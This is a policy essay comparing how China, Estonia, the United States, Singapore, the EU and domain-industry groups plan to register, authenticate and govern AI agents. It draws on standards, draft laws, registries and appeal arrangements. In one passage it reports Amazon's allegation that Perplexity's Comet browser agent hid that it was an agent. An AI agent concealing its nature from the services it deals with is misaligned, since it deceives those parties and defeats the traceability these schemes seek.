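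China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China), its economic planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology jointly issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents on 8 May. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes them as guidelines. The document sets policy for officials and companies but is not a law.

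Under item 4, on an "intelligent internet", officials are to "explore the creation of agent registration platforms", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026). A platform would manage agents' digital identities, handle searches and hold statements of what each agent can do. People could use it to look up an agent's developer, interface and compliance certificates. The word "explore" permits experiments but sets no deadline, and the item does not specify an operator.

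Item 11 sorts agents by risk. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where agents may be used, and can require companies to file details, pass tests and recall faulty products. For everyday and office uses, the three bodies would rely mainly on companies' own assessments and platforms' rules. An agent that books boiler repairs would probably fall under the lighter rules.

The industry ministry followed with a plan for AI and telecommunications from 2026 to 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued implementation opinions on innovative development* (2026) dates the plan to 3 June, and the ministry published it on 10 June. The plan includes the agent internet among the technologies to be developed, according to China Policy's *MIIT sets three year AI+ telecoms plan* (2026) and a Securities Times (证券时报) headline, *工信部：加强智能体互联网等一批关键核心技术攻关*.

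The agent internet is therefore a research goal in the June plan, not a service anyone has to provide. The ministry explained all 17 of the plan's tasks in *进一步推动人工智能与信息通信深度融合创新发展* (2026), published in the trade newspaper 中国电子报, without mentioning the registration or authentication of agents. The Chinese word for scheduling, 调度, occurs twice there, but neither passage is about dividing tasks among agents. The first describes network equipment that can sense, schedule and optimise traffic (业务感知、调度、优化), and the second describes leased lines that telecoms companies can open quickly and schedule flexibly (灵活调度).

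The closest the explanation comes to mentioning an agent internet is the phrase 打造自主智能体通信协议. This could mean building China's own protocols for communication between agents, or protocols for communication between autonomous agents. Either way, the surrounding sentence is about agents that help run telecoms networks.

On 17 July, the Cyberspace Administration and other organisations proposed a Global Cooperation Initiative on Mutual Trust, Interconnection and Interoperability of Intelligent Agents. They want countries to cooperate on ways of identifying agents, technical interfaces, and shared infrastructure that doesn't tie users to one company. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) stresses that the initiative is a non-binding invitation.

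The most specific plan for shared services is *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), a September plan for the information and communications industry up to 2030. Its box on building a network for agents lists four basic capabilities: managing agents' registration, authenticating their identity, establishing who owns them and resolving their addresses (注册管理、身份认证、权属认定、寻址解析). These would be provided partly through an upgraded domain name system and gateways between networks. The plan also provides for trial networks, and for nodes abroad to serve agents from other countries.

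| Document | Legal force | Registration | Authentication | Scheduling of agents' tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May Opinions, item 4 | Policy guidance | Platforms to "explore" | Digital identities, with research on trusted connections | Not included |
| June plan, as the ministry explained it | Ministry plan | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| GB/Z 185-2026 standards | Technical guidance | Yes | Yes | A hoped-for benefit, with no part of its own |
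| July initiative | Invitation | Common ways of identifying agents | No specific method | Not mentioned |
| Plan to 2030 | Industry plan | Yes | Yes | Not included |

China has national plans for registering and authenticating agents, but its scheduling plans concern computing power and networks, not agents. China Policy cites Pan Helin, a member of an industry ministry expert committee, who named missing scheduling protocols as a bottleneck, apparently in coordinating different kinds of computing hardware.

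### Seven standards that companies may ignore

The technical detail is in a series of national standards called *Artificial intelligence – Agent interconnection* (GB/Z 185-2026), which the State Administration for Market Regulation released on 26 June. GB/Z marks guiding technical documents, which companies are not legally required to follow, while GB marks mandatory standards and GB/T recommended ones. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes the purpose of the series as a unified way of managing the identities of all AI agents.

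The standards authority chose this status for speed. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), written for European companies and standards bodies, explains that in new fields the authority now issues guidance first to build agreement quickly. The authority plans to recruit organisations to test the identity codes, gather their experience, and then make the standards for the codes mandatory, but it has given no date. Standards for auditing agents and for trade involving them are due to follow, but SESEC couldn't establish whether those would be mandatory.

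According to 马 (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, the China Electronics Standardization Institute led the drafting, and participants included Huawei, Tsinghua University and Inspur's business-software company. The article gives the number of documents as eight, but the official list has seven. The table summarises the documents, based on the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), and adds the closest counterpart elsewhere.

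| Part | What it covers | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General architecture | How the whole system divides into five domains | None |
| 2. Identity code | The format of codes, and how to assign and manage them | Names in the Agent Name Service (ANS) |
| 3. Identity management | Registration, accounts, credentials and authentication | The ANS registry and its certificates |
| 4. Agent description | How to describe an agent's abilities, and publish and update the description | A2A's agent card |
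| 5. Agent discovery | How one agent finds another | Directories such as AGNTCY's |
| 6. Agent interaction | Exchanges between two agents, within a group, or a mixture of both | A2A's messages and tasks |
| 7. Tool invocation | How an agent uses outside tools, including data formats | MCP |

Part 1's five domains are groups of functions. The boiler repair would involve all of them:

- In the **user domain**, the resident asks for a repair and receives the result.
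- The **agent domain** contains the assistant and the firm's agent. Each keeps its own identity and description up to date, authenticates the other and does its share of the work.
- The **management service domain** provides identities, credentials and authentication.
- The **interconnection service domain** stores agents' descriptions, answers searches and routes messages.
- The **resource access domain** connects agents to tools, such as the firm's calendar.

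The shared services are in the management and interconnection domains. Separating the two domains is sensible because a company that issues identities then doesn't have to run the directory too. ANS made the same separation in its second version. The ministry's account doesn't rule out one organisation running both. That organisation could see who registered an agent, who searched for it and, if it also routed messages, who contacted it.

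### How an agent would get a code and use it

Organisations called identity registration service providers allot the codes. For the boiler firm, the process would go as follows:

1. The firm applies to a provider to register its agent.
2. The provider verifies the agent.
3. If the agent passes, the provider opens an account for it, allots an identity code and issues credentials.
4. The firm registers and publishes a description of what the agent can do.
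5. The provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration.

Each code belongs to a single agent and is hierarchical, like a telephone number with country and area codes. In its account, the ministry doesn't explain what the levels stand for or what evidence a provider must examine in the second step. A provider could check a company's registration papers, test the agent's behaviour or simply confirm that the form is complete, and these checks would give the resident very different levels of assurance.

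More thorough checks also reduce the number of agents the system can handle. If an employee spent ten minutes on each application, checking a million agents would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 83 people. Wang Xiaoyun, chief scientist at China Mobile, expects networks to eventually connect hundreds of billions of things, including agents, models and data. At anything like that scale, providers would have to automate most checks.

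Suspension improves on the designs of ANS and Alibaba Cloud, which offer only permanent revocation. If someone stole the boiler firm's key, the provider could suspend the agent within minutes and reactivate it the next day with new credentials, and the firm would keep its code and the reputation attached to it.

When the assistant later contacts the firm's agent, the standards require both to prove who they are before they discuss the boiler:

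1. The assistant finds the firm's agent through the discovery service.
2. Each agent authenticates the other with its credentials.
3. The result and the credentials determine whether the two may connect and what each may access.
4. Similar checks apply when either agent uses an outside tool.

The ministry describes this sequence but does not specify the cryptography. One option would be the challenge-response method used with decentralized identifiers.

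Because both sides must authenticate, the resident's assistant would need a registered identity just as the firm's agent does. Under Web Bot Auth, an assistant can choose not to sign its requests. If the resident's assistant showed every company the same code, the companies could combine their records about the resident. The ministry's account doesn't mention separate identifiers for each service, and a rule of one code per agent seems unlikely to allow them.

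The ministry's account also leaves out the resident's 300-euro limit, so the firm would still need something like a delegation token or a payment mandate.

It is also unclear what counts as one agent. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said at a conference in November that agents, unlike ordinary apps, keep learning and changing. They can also call other agents, which makes it hard to assign responsibility. A provider can update a registration, but if the boiler firm changes its agent's model or instructions, someone has to decide whether the old code still applies. ANS has the same problem with its version numbers.

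### The Agent Interconnection Protocol

The Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP) is China's own set of rules for communication between agents, and its name predates the standards. Sinocism's translation of the May Opinions gives AIP as an example of the national and industry standards that officials should promote. SESEC describes it as a domestic protocol that the GB/Z 185 series introduces, and uses the plural, "Agent Interconnection Protocols". AIP therefore seems to be a family of rules for the different stages of an exchange, with the seven documents as its official description.

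Its development began at least a year earlier. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2025, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and more than 80 other organisations launched a joint effort to develop agent protocols. Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom were among the 27 organisations that became the first to pilot AIP in December 2025. 马 reports that Inspur's business-software company has since tested the standards in its own operations, but the article relies on the company's account and gives no results.

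The ministry justifies a separate Chinese system by arguing that protocols such as MCP and A2A have not produced international agreement and don't fully meet the industry's needs. It is partly right about the industry's needs. Under A2A, agents must obtain credentials outside the protocol. A2A describes several ways to find an agent's card, including registries, but doesn't set a standard interface for searching them. GB/Z 185 has parts on both identity and discovery. But these gaps are a stronger reason to add the missing pieces to A2A than to write new rules for messages and tools.

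Chinese companies still use the international protocols. Huawei's assistant Celia uses A2A, and Geopolitechs notes that Huawei and Lenovo have both joined the Linux Foundation's association for agent standards. A company that sells in China and abroad may therefore have to support two systems. A gateway could translate an AIP message into an A2A one fairly easily, but it couldn't make a foreign firm trust the Chinese provider that issued the sender's credential, so the national systems would remain split.

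### What is running

By late July, providers had issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents in what officials called key industries. They handed out the first batch at a ceremony in Beijing, according to *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻. The report doesn't name the providers or the companies that received codes. It also doesn't give the number of agents that have used their codes to deal with another company's agent, which would be a much better measure of progress than the number of codes issued.

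Two registration services have appeared since. On 9 October the Securities Times (证券时报) reported in *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) had begun trial operation of an identity network for agents. CAICT is a research institute under the industry ministry. Its network registers identifiers, checks identities, resolves addresses and helps agents find others with a given ability. The network relies on centres in Beijing, Xiamen and elsewhere, and companies, universities and individual developers can apply to join.

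On 4 November, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, the organisers of a forum launched a platform for registering agents' identities and resolving them across different systems. *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (崔, 2026), a Science and Technology Daily report on the launch, does not name the platform's operator. The forum also produced a second cooperation initiative, for open and non-discriminatory international standards, and a self-discipline pact with eight measures. The pact is voluntary for the industry, so it has even less force than the standards.

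China now has at least three public ways to register an agent: CAICT's network, the Wuzhen platform, and Alibaba Cloud's service, which works with CNNIC. The first batch of national codes may have come through a fourth. Neither of the autumn announcements explains whether the new service issues the codes defined in GB/Z 185, recognises codes from elsewhere or uses its own format. If the formats differ, the boiler firm might have to register several times to reach every household, which the standards are meant to prevent.

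The authorities may be trying several designs before they choose one, which would fit the plan to gather experience before making the codes mandatory. Rivalry between departments could also explain the several designs. The China Electronics Standardization Institute and CAICT both belong to the industry ministry, while CNNIC belongs to the Cyberspace Administration. The announcements of the two new services include no registration figures, so July's 2,000 seems to be the latest public count of codes.

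### A remedy for confusion, or a point of control

Officials present the codes as a solution to two practical problems: agents from different suppliers often can't work together, and when an agent causes trouble, its victims can't always find out whose it is. 央视新闻 describes the results as "islands" of intelligence. Both problems also exist outside China. If each agent had one code and every exchange started with authentication, a booking would be much easier to trace. Businesses also see a commercial benefit. Chen Liang, an executive at Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, argued at Wuzhen that agents will spread only as far as people are willing to entrust tasks to them.

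The case for compulsory identity codes rests mainly on traceability. A code would let the boiler firm look up the agent behind ten false bookings, provided the registry had a record of the owner and its operator would tell the firm. Codes do less for compatibility, because agents need a common message format to work together, and the industry could adopt one without any central allocation of identities.

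The same services would also let the state watch agents and cut them off. The plan to 2030 includes, in the same box as registration and authentication, a system to monitor agents throughout their existence, issue warnings and exercise "security control" (安全管控) over them. Elsewhere it calls for tighter lifelong management of telephone users' real-name registrations. Under the May Opinions, registration platforms would help people to look up agents and to manage information about them.

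A compulsory code would strengthen these powers. At present, a regulator that objects to an agent has to pursue its operator or persuade each platform to block it. If every service had to check for a valid code, a single suspension would stop the agent everywhere. Regulators could use this to stop the boiler firm's agent if someone hijacked it, but they could just as easily stop an agent that helps people gather news the authorities dislike.

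The documents also set some limits on control. Under the May Opinions, low-risk agents face mostly self-assessment, and users have the final say over what their agents do. Registering an agent doesn't by itself reveal its messages, especially if agents communicate directly instead of through a routing service. Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way", and so far that seems accurate, since the authorities have promoted the use of agents far more actively than they have restricted it.

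The two readings are compatible, because the same features let both a cheated customer and the police trace an agent. The balance between them will depend on rules that the authorities have yet to publish, above all on whether a service may deal with an agent that has no code. If this is allowed, people with a reason to avoid registration could keep using unregistered agents for ordinary tasks. A ban would give the providers control over access for everyone, including foreign companies, which SESEC warns may need a Chinese code to stay in the market.

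It also matters who may order a suspension and on what evidence, because a boiler firm whose agent is wrongly suspended could lose a week's bookings in the middle of winter. The ministry's account covers suspending and reactivating an agent, but it includes no deadline for deciding a case and no way for the owner to appeal.

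## Plans in Estonia, the United States and other countries

Estonia plans to give its residents a second official number that their software can act under. The government announced the plan on 17 June 2026, after an advisory board set up by Prime Minister Kristen Michal agreed to go ahead with "AI ID codes". According to the Estonian Government's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), an agent could act for a person, company or organisation within clear limits, and others could verify and audit what it did. The text does not give the agent any rights of its own.

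Many readers thought Estonia planned to give AI agents legal rights. Bloomberg's headline was "Estonia to grant AI bots legal rights with personal ID numbers", and a former minister suggested that Estonia was preparing to create the first official non-human member of society, although companies are already legal persons in Estonia, as elsewhere. Ilves, formerly the Estonian government's chief information officer, corrects these reports in an essay labelled as a personal view, not government policy. Ilves writes that Estonia is "not (now) aiming" to grant agents new rights or legal personhood. The word "now" allows for a later change in that aim, but neither text proposes one.

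The government's wording contributed to the confusion. Its June announcement promised "digital identities for AI agents". According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), the economy minister, Liina Vahtras, was explaining by October that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give agents identities of their own.

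### A second number for the same person

Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code, and state registries, banks, pharmacies and schools all file their records under it. The code isn't secret. Ilves notes that it appears on invoices and class lists, and that it is no use to a thief on its own, because signing in also requires a PIN and something like an ID card or a phone app. Estonians sign in this way nearly 500 million times a year, or about once a day for each of the country's almost 1.4 million people.

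Estonia's system of mandates builds on these codes. An accountant who files a company's taxes signs in with their own code, and the tax portal checks what the company has allowed them to do. Each mandate records who grants the authority, who receives it, what it covers and when it ends. An AI agent has no code, so it can't be named as the recipient and has to use its owner's login to do the same job.

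The design Ilves described in August would fill this gap with a linked code. The code would have the same format as a personal code but probably begin with 9, and a separate register would connect it to its owner. The first digit of a human code shows the holder's sex and century of birth, and no person's code begins with 9, so a clerk or program could immediately tell the two apart.

For the boiler repair, the design might work like this:

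1. The resident signs in with an ID card and requests a linked code.
2. The resident gives that code a mandate to draw up payments of up to 300 euros in total until Friday.
3. The assistant signs in to the resident's bank under the linked code.
4. The bank looks up the mandate, which shows that software is acting, for whom and within what limits.
5. The assistant draws up a payment of 240 euros to the boiler firm, and the resident approves it.

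The bank would refuse a payment over the limit, as it would with a delegation token, but Estonian banks and public offices already run systems that enforce such limits for human representatives.

The June announcement lists similar powers: an agent might be allowed only to view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment or spend up to a fixed amount. Mandates can be much narrower. Ilves counts at least 191 separate permissions for tax and customs reporting alone. Few people will read them all to let an agent prepare one tax return. Unless the tax office offers bundles such as "prepare my return but don't submit it", many will probably grant every permission, giving the agent the unlimited access that the plan is meant to prevent.

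The linked code would represent the owner's software in general, not one agent. Ilves cites Taavi Kotka, an earlier government chief information officer, who points out that a person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day. Giving them all one lasting identity would avoid the constant re-registration that the Agent Name Service would require if operators followed its rules literally.

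But the bank could not tell from the code which company runs the agent or which model it uses. Web Bot Auth identifies the operator's domain but not the principal. A bank that wanted to block one faulty assistant without locking out its customer's other software would need both the code and Web Bot Auth.

### Who would answer for the agent

The announcement states that it must be clear "who is ultimately responsible" but doesn't assign responsibility to anyone. *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов* (Pruul, 2026) reports that one purpose of the code is to link an agent's actions to a specific person. The owner would therefore be the first to receive a complaint.

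This doesn't mean the owner should always pay. A company whose accountant makes a careless mistake may have to correct its tax return and pay any penalty, but it can claim the money back from the accountant. The owner of an agent would have to claim against the company that runs it, whose terms of service probably limit its liability. A register that lists only the owner doesn't help with that claim.

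Mandates would settle some disputes, however. If the bank let through a 350-euro payment under a 300-euro mandate, the record would show that the bank made the mistake. The resident would have a much weaker case against the bank if the payment stayed within the limit but went to a swindler.

### From announcement to bill

The plan narrowed between June and October. The original idea was to let both people and companies register agents, with several agents per person. Daily Baltic, summarising a report by the public broadcaster ERR, describes a later draft under which only individuals could register agents, one each, until the government had assessed how the system worked.

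The resident could therefore register an assistant, but the boiler firm, if it is a company, couldn't register its booking agent. The firm's registration would be more useful to the resident, who needs to know who is coming to work on a gas appliance. The draft would also let authorities check whose agent a code belongs to. If private firms couldn't make the same check, the boiler firm would receive a code it couldn't look up.

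Other government bodies and interested parties had 12 days to comment on the draft, as Pruul reported in *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах* (2026). Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, wrote 11 pages of objections. It called the draft incomplete and contradictory, warned that it could be dangerous in that form, and advised ministries not to approve it. No ministry approved it by the deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that did.

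Cybernetica's main technical objection is that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. Arne Ansper, its development manager, told ERR that an agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, comparable to those of an ID card. If people gave broad authority to agents with weaker protection, the whole system could become less secure. Cybernetica developed technology behind Smart-ID, one of Estonia's sign-in apps, so it has a commercial interest in strong authentication, but the objection seems right. Anyone can type a number that isn't secret, so a linked code without a cryptographic key would be no better proof of an agent's identity than the name "ChatGPT-User" in a web request.

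Copying the ID-card system that people use wouldn't be enough for agents, because it relies on a person entering a PIN. An agent that had to ask for the PIN every time couldn't do much while its owner was asleep. It could store the PIN instead, but then an attacker who hijacked the agent could sign anything the owner could. It would be better to give each agent a separate key that works only within a mandate and that the owner can cancel without replacing an ID card.

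Estonian mandates are also of limited use when people give agents their credit card details to buy cheap flights, which Vahtras cites as a reason for the state to regulate agents. A foreign airline has no access to the mandates and would still ask for the card number. A virtual card with a spending limit, which some banks already offer, would protect the traveller better.

*Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved a bill on 12 November that would amend the Public Information Act to let people register an agent code. The bill still has to pass parliament, which faces an election in March 2027, and unfinished bills lapse when a new parliament takes over. Supporters call the plan bold, while critics call it a publicity stunt. A trial in which banks and the tax office accepted a few hundred linked codes, backed by real keys, would do more to settle that argument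 than the bill.

### The United States: standards and internal identities

American work on agent identity has focused on helping organisations control their own agents. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The initiative supports industry-led standards, encourages open-source protocols and researches agents' security and identity, but it doesn't create a registry.

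In the same month, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents, and invited comments until 2 April. The centre works with companies to show how existing products and standards can solve a security problem. Its paper asks, among other things:

- whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task
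- how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys
- how to grant an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do
- how to record that an agent is acting for a particular person
- how to limit the damage when planted instructions hijack an agent

The candidate answers include OAuth, OpenID Connect, MCP and SPIFFE, a standard for workload identity. Most of these already have users, so the project could produce practical advice sooner than a new protocol could be developed. But the paper concentrates on agents inside organisations, where one employer can decide which login system everybody uses. The company that hosts the boiler firm's agent could use the advice to keep the agent out of its payroll files, but the advice would not give the resident's assistant, which belongs to someone outside that company, any information about the firm.

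Doug Cossa's proposal has an even narrower setting. Cossa, the chief information officer for the US intelligence community, called at a defence intelligence conference in August 2026 for a common identity system covering AI agents, people and devices. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), whose headline could be read as saying that he heads the intelligence community, compares such an identity to a digital birth certificate. The article relies on a report in Breaking Defense.

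Cossa's argument starts from "zero trust", a security approach that gives each user or device as little access as possible, and none merely for being inside the network. Cossa says agents conflict with this approach because organisations give them everything they need to operate independently. The government has no single system for identifying agents across its agencies. Cossa's office has paid for a shared identity service and planned to start pilots in the autumn.

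The US intelligence community has 18 member organisations. If each pair had to agree on how to recognise the other's agents, they would need 153 agreements (18 × 17 ÷ 2). One reason to share a common service is that it needs only 18 connections. A common identity doesn't reduce an agent's access by itself, but it lets administrators give each agent its own limits and cut off one agent without stopping the rest.

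A public registry would need different rules. An intelligence agency can order its staff to register every agent, inspect the software and discipline anyone who disobeys. It would also want to keep the list secret, because the names and permissions of its agents could reveal what it is investigating. A registry for boiler firms has to accept unknown applicants, can't inspect most of their software, and is of little use unless outsiders can consult it. So successful pilots in Cossa's system would be only weak evidence that a public registry could work.

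### Singapore and the European Union

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the government published in January 2026, gives voluntary advice to organisations that use agents. It recommends that each agent have a unique identity linked to a responsible person, department or supervising agent. It also recommends that organisations record when a person delegates authority to an agent, and that people not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves, which is the rule that authority can only shrink as it passes down a chain. But each organisation keeps its own records, so the resident would have nowhere to check even if the boiler firm followed all the advice.

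The European Union's identity wallets come closer to helping strangers. Member states must offer their residents a wallet, usually a phone app, by the end of 2026. Its owner can use it to prove their identity, show selected facts from signed credentials and sign documents. The regulation behind the wallets defines a user as a person or an organisation, or someone representing either, and has no provisions for AI agents.

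Some of the wallet's contents would still be useful in the boiler repair. The regulation requires states to make certain facts verifiable, including public permits and licences, and mandates to represent a person or company. If the gas licence is a public permit, the engineer could prove that it is genuine. A company that wants to accept wallets must first register with its national authority, so the resident could also learn who is asking for personal details.

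EU law reserves electronic signatures for human beings and requires the more secure kinds to be under the signer's control, so the assistant couldn't take over the wallet. It could, however, prepare a contract with the boiler firm and send it to the resident's phone for signature.

| Model | Who registers | Compulsory? | What is verified | Discovery or scheduling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's agent code | Individuals, with one agent each under the October draft | No | Who owns the code; how the agent would prove its own identity is the disputed part | Neither |
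| NIST's identity project | Nobody; organisations would manage their own agents | No | Whatever each organisation chooses to check | Neither |
| US intelligence service | Agencies, for internal use | Agencies could require it | Identity, as a basis for access | Neither |
| Singapore's framework | Each organisation, in its own records | No | The agent's identity and who delegated authority to it | No shared service |
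| EU wallets | Companies that accept wallets; agents can't register | For those companies, yes; people can choose whether to use a wallet | The user's identity and facts such as licences | Neither |

An Estonian resident with a code and a mandate would still need a search engine or a directory to find a boiler firm. China's standards, by contrast, have a part on discovery, but none on scheduling.

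The code would also be much less useful outside Estonia. EU rules require public services to accept certain electronic identities from other member states, but those rules cover people and organisations, not AI agents. An Estonian with a summer house in Latvia could personally sign in to the Latvian tax office's online service, but the office would have no duty to recognise an agent's code beginning with 9.

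## Who would run the services and set the standards

An Estonian agent's code may not work in Latvia because no organisation decides for both countries whose agents to recognise. Domain names have had a coordinating organisation since 1998. Several of the companies proposing identity systems for agents sell or manage domain names, and they want to build on that system.

### How domain names divide the work

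ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, sets policy for domain names. It decides which endings may exist, such as .com or .shop, and contracts with a company to run each one. That company, the registry operator, keeps the master list of names under its ending, as Verisign does for .com. Registrars, such as GoDaddy, sell names to the public and pass the orders to the registry operator. Country endings such as .cn follow national rules instead.

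Each domain ending, such as .com, can have only one master list of names, because a name with two owners would be useless. But many registrars can sell names from that list, and a firm that dislikes its registrar can move to another and keep its name.

The system also has procedures for problems that agent registries have barely addressed. A registrar can suspend a name if the owner breaks its terms, and a court can order a registry operator to do the same. If a trademark owner complains that the boiler firm's name copies theirs, an outside panel decides the case, and the complainant normally pays the fee of about $1,500. Yearly fees from name owners fund the whole system. Registry operators under contract to ICANN must leave copies of their records with a third party. When the operator of .wed failed in 2017, ICANN brought in an emergency operator to keep the names working.

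Agent Community, a group bidding for a new .agent domain ending, would divide the work the same way. Its members would propose rules within ICANN's requirements, and a separate registrar would handle the technical work and billing. Keeping policy separate from sales makes sense for agents too, since a company that earns money from each registration has a reason to write lax rules.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A name needs a single master list, but an agent can hold credentials from several registries at once, much as a person can carry both a passport and a driving licence. If the agent's name is based on a domain, the domain name system already guarantees that nobody else has it. So there is little technical need for a second worldwide monopoly.

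An agent registry also has less power of its own than a domain name registry. The boiler firm would be hard to reach without a domain name, but its agent could still respond to requests if it were unregistered. The registry matters only if assistants, banks or marketplaces refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

People will also expect more of an agent registry than of a domain name registry such as Verisign, which nobody asks to remove a .com name because its owner does poor work. Agent Community's planned rules include safety standards that an agent must meet to keep its name. Somebody would have to investigate complaints, hear from the agent's owner and make a decision, which costs far more than keeping a list of names.

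### Four ways to run the registries

| Arrangement | Who can refuse or remove an agent | Who hears appeals | Who pays | If the operator fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One global root | The root, or a registry below it | The body that sets the root's rules, or a panel it appoints | Registrants, through their registries | New entries and cancellations stop everywhere |
| Federated registries | Each registry for its own agents; relying parties can reject a whole registry | The registry, or an outside panel if the members agree on one | Registrants or sponsors | Agents move to another registry, if it accepts their records |
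| Platform registries | The platform | The platform, then perhaps a court | The platform, which recovers the cost from commissions or advertising | Listings and ratings may disappear |
| State registries | An authority or a provider it licenses | An official body or court, where the law allows it | Taxpayers or registrants | The state can appoint a replacement |

OpenAgenet (OAN) comes closest to the first arrangement. As Xu's November monograph describes it, OAN's Root authorises the other services, distributes agents' records to directories and governs the shared labels for their abilities. The resident's assistant would follow one set of rules, but the Root could shut any agent out of the whole network.

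ICANN has a similar power over domain endings. In 2022 it refused Ukraine's request to remove Russia's .ru ending because it considers neutrality part of its job. The operator of a root for agents would probably get such requests more often, since it would be easier to argue that an agent had done something wrong. If the root failed, directories could keep searching their copies for a while, but nobody could add a boiler firm or cancel an agent whose key had been stolen.

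*Federated registries* reduce the damage one operator can do, but any registry that checks applicants poorly can put everyone who relies on the system at risk. Web certificates already work this way. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, Dutch government websites had to replace their certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

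Browser makers, rather than an international body, expelled the certificate authority DigiNotar. They could do this because they choose which authorities their software trusts. In a federation of agent registries, the companies that make assistants would probably have the same power. If the three most popular assistants did not use a registry, the firms listed in it would lose most of their customers, regardless of the federation's charter.

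A *platform* already decides which sellers it admits and could easily do the same for agents. One such platform, Amazon, sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, hid that it was an agent. Perplexity replied that Comet was the customer's authorised representative. Chaffer, in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, agrees with Amazon that agents must identify themselves but doesn't want Amazon to own the means of identification. Chaffer proposes splitting the authority so that the principal decides on whose behalf the agent acts and the platform decides where it may act.

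That split is reasonable, but Amazon could still shut out an agent with valid credentials. Chaffer recognises this danger and argues for fair access to the systems agents need. An open identity standard can't guarantee that access, so it would have to come from competition law or the platform's own interest in sales.

A *state registry* has the strongest claim to act against dishonest registrants, because courts can review its decisions and the police can enforce them. But the protection it offers depends on the law behind it. For example, the ministry's account of China's identity codes describes no way to appeal an agent's suspension.

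Appeals are expensive for any of the four. Suppose a registry charges 10 euros a year per agent, and a disputed removal takes ten hours of staff time at 60 euros an hour. One dispute would use up the yearly fees of 60 agents. If the registry charged the boiler firm for its appeal, the firm might not be able to afford it, so registries with low fees will tend either to remove agents without a hearing or not to remove them at all.

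Federation seems the best of the four options for everyday uses, provided that its members agree to some of ICANN's rules. Each registry should give reasons for a removal, pay into a fund for independent appeals and leave a copy of its records with an outside party. States can then set stricter requirements for actions such as opening a bank account.

### Who controls ANS and DNSid

The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties an agent's identity to a domain name. The Linux Foundation (2026) promised a federated system without proprietary registries or central control when it announced its plans for ANS in June. GoDaddy is currently active at every level. It sells the domain names that registrants need and runs a production registry. It also employs three of the five steering committee members, according to Rudra (2026) in *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*. The other two are Ken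 Huang of DistributedApps.ai and Michael Kantor of Hashgraph Online.

GoDaddy's majority on the committee should end within twelve months of the launch. The charter requires an election by then, after which no company may hold half the seats or more, so GoDaddy could keep at most two seats on a committee of five. The charter also calls for public meetings. Until the election, GoDaddy's employees can outvote the others on anything that needs only a simple majority, and early decisions about a protocol are often the hardest to reverse.

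The committee guides technical direction, governance and escalated decisions, according to the Agent Name Service home page. It therefore oversees the standard, like the policy layer of the domain name system. If GoDaddy's registry refused the boiler firm, the firm would have to appeal to GoDaddy first, and a vote on the specification wouldn't restore its registration.

Relying on a domain name also gives other organizations, such as the domain registrar, some control over the agent. If the firm's registrar suspends bookings.example.com, the agent loses its address and can no longer prove control of the name, even if the agent registry has no complaint against the agent.

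GoDaddy's public claims about ANS need checking, though its interest in ANS doesn't make the design bad. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026) argues that agents need an open identity system so that they don't end up in private silos. Sine is GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, as the article discloses. Sine also claims that ANS lets a business verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version, but GoDaddy concedes in its own design document that nothing ties the version label to the running code.

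Sine gives the example of a supplier that secretly buys a purchasing agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's products. ANS would have trouble catching this. It might detect a change in the domain's registered owner, but if the supplier bought the whole company that owned the domain, the record could stay the same.

The project that Vint Cerf joined in July also comes from the domain industry. Cerf helped design the protocols that connect the Internet's networks and later chaired ICANN's board. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left Google after 20 years and became an adviser to Innovation Labs, which was then a division of Identity Digital. Identity Digital runs domain registries and says it has more than 34 million names.

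The division's design, DNSid, would give each agent a name under a domain that the responsible person or company controls. Records in DNS would point to the agent's keys, status and history. Unlike ordinary authentication, DNSid is meant to keep somebody answerable after the agent has been retired or changed its keys. If an assistant made ten false bookings and its operator then switched it off, the boiler firm could still find out who had been responsible. Someone would have to store the history, and pay for the storage, long after the operator had lost interest.

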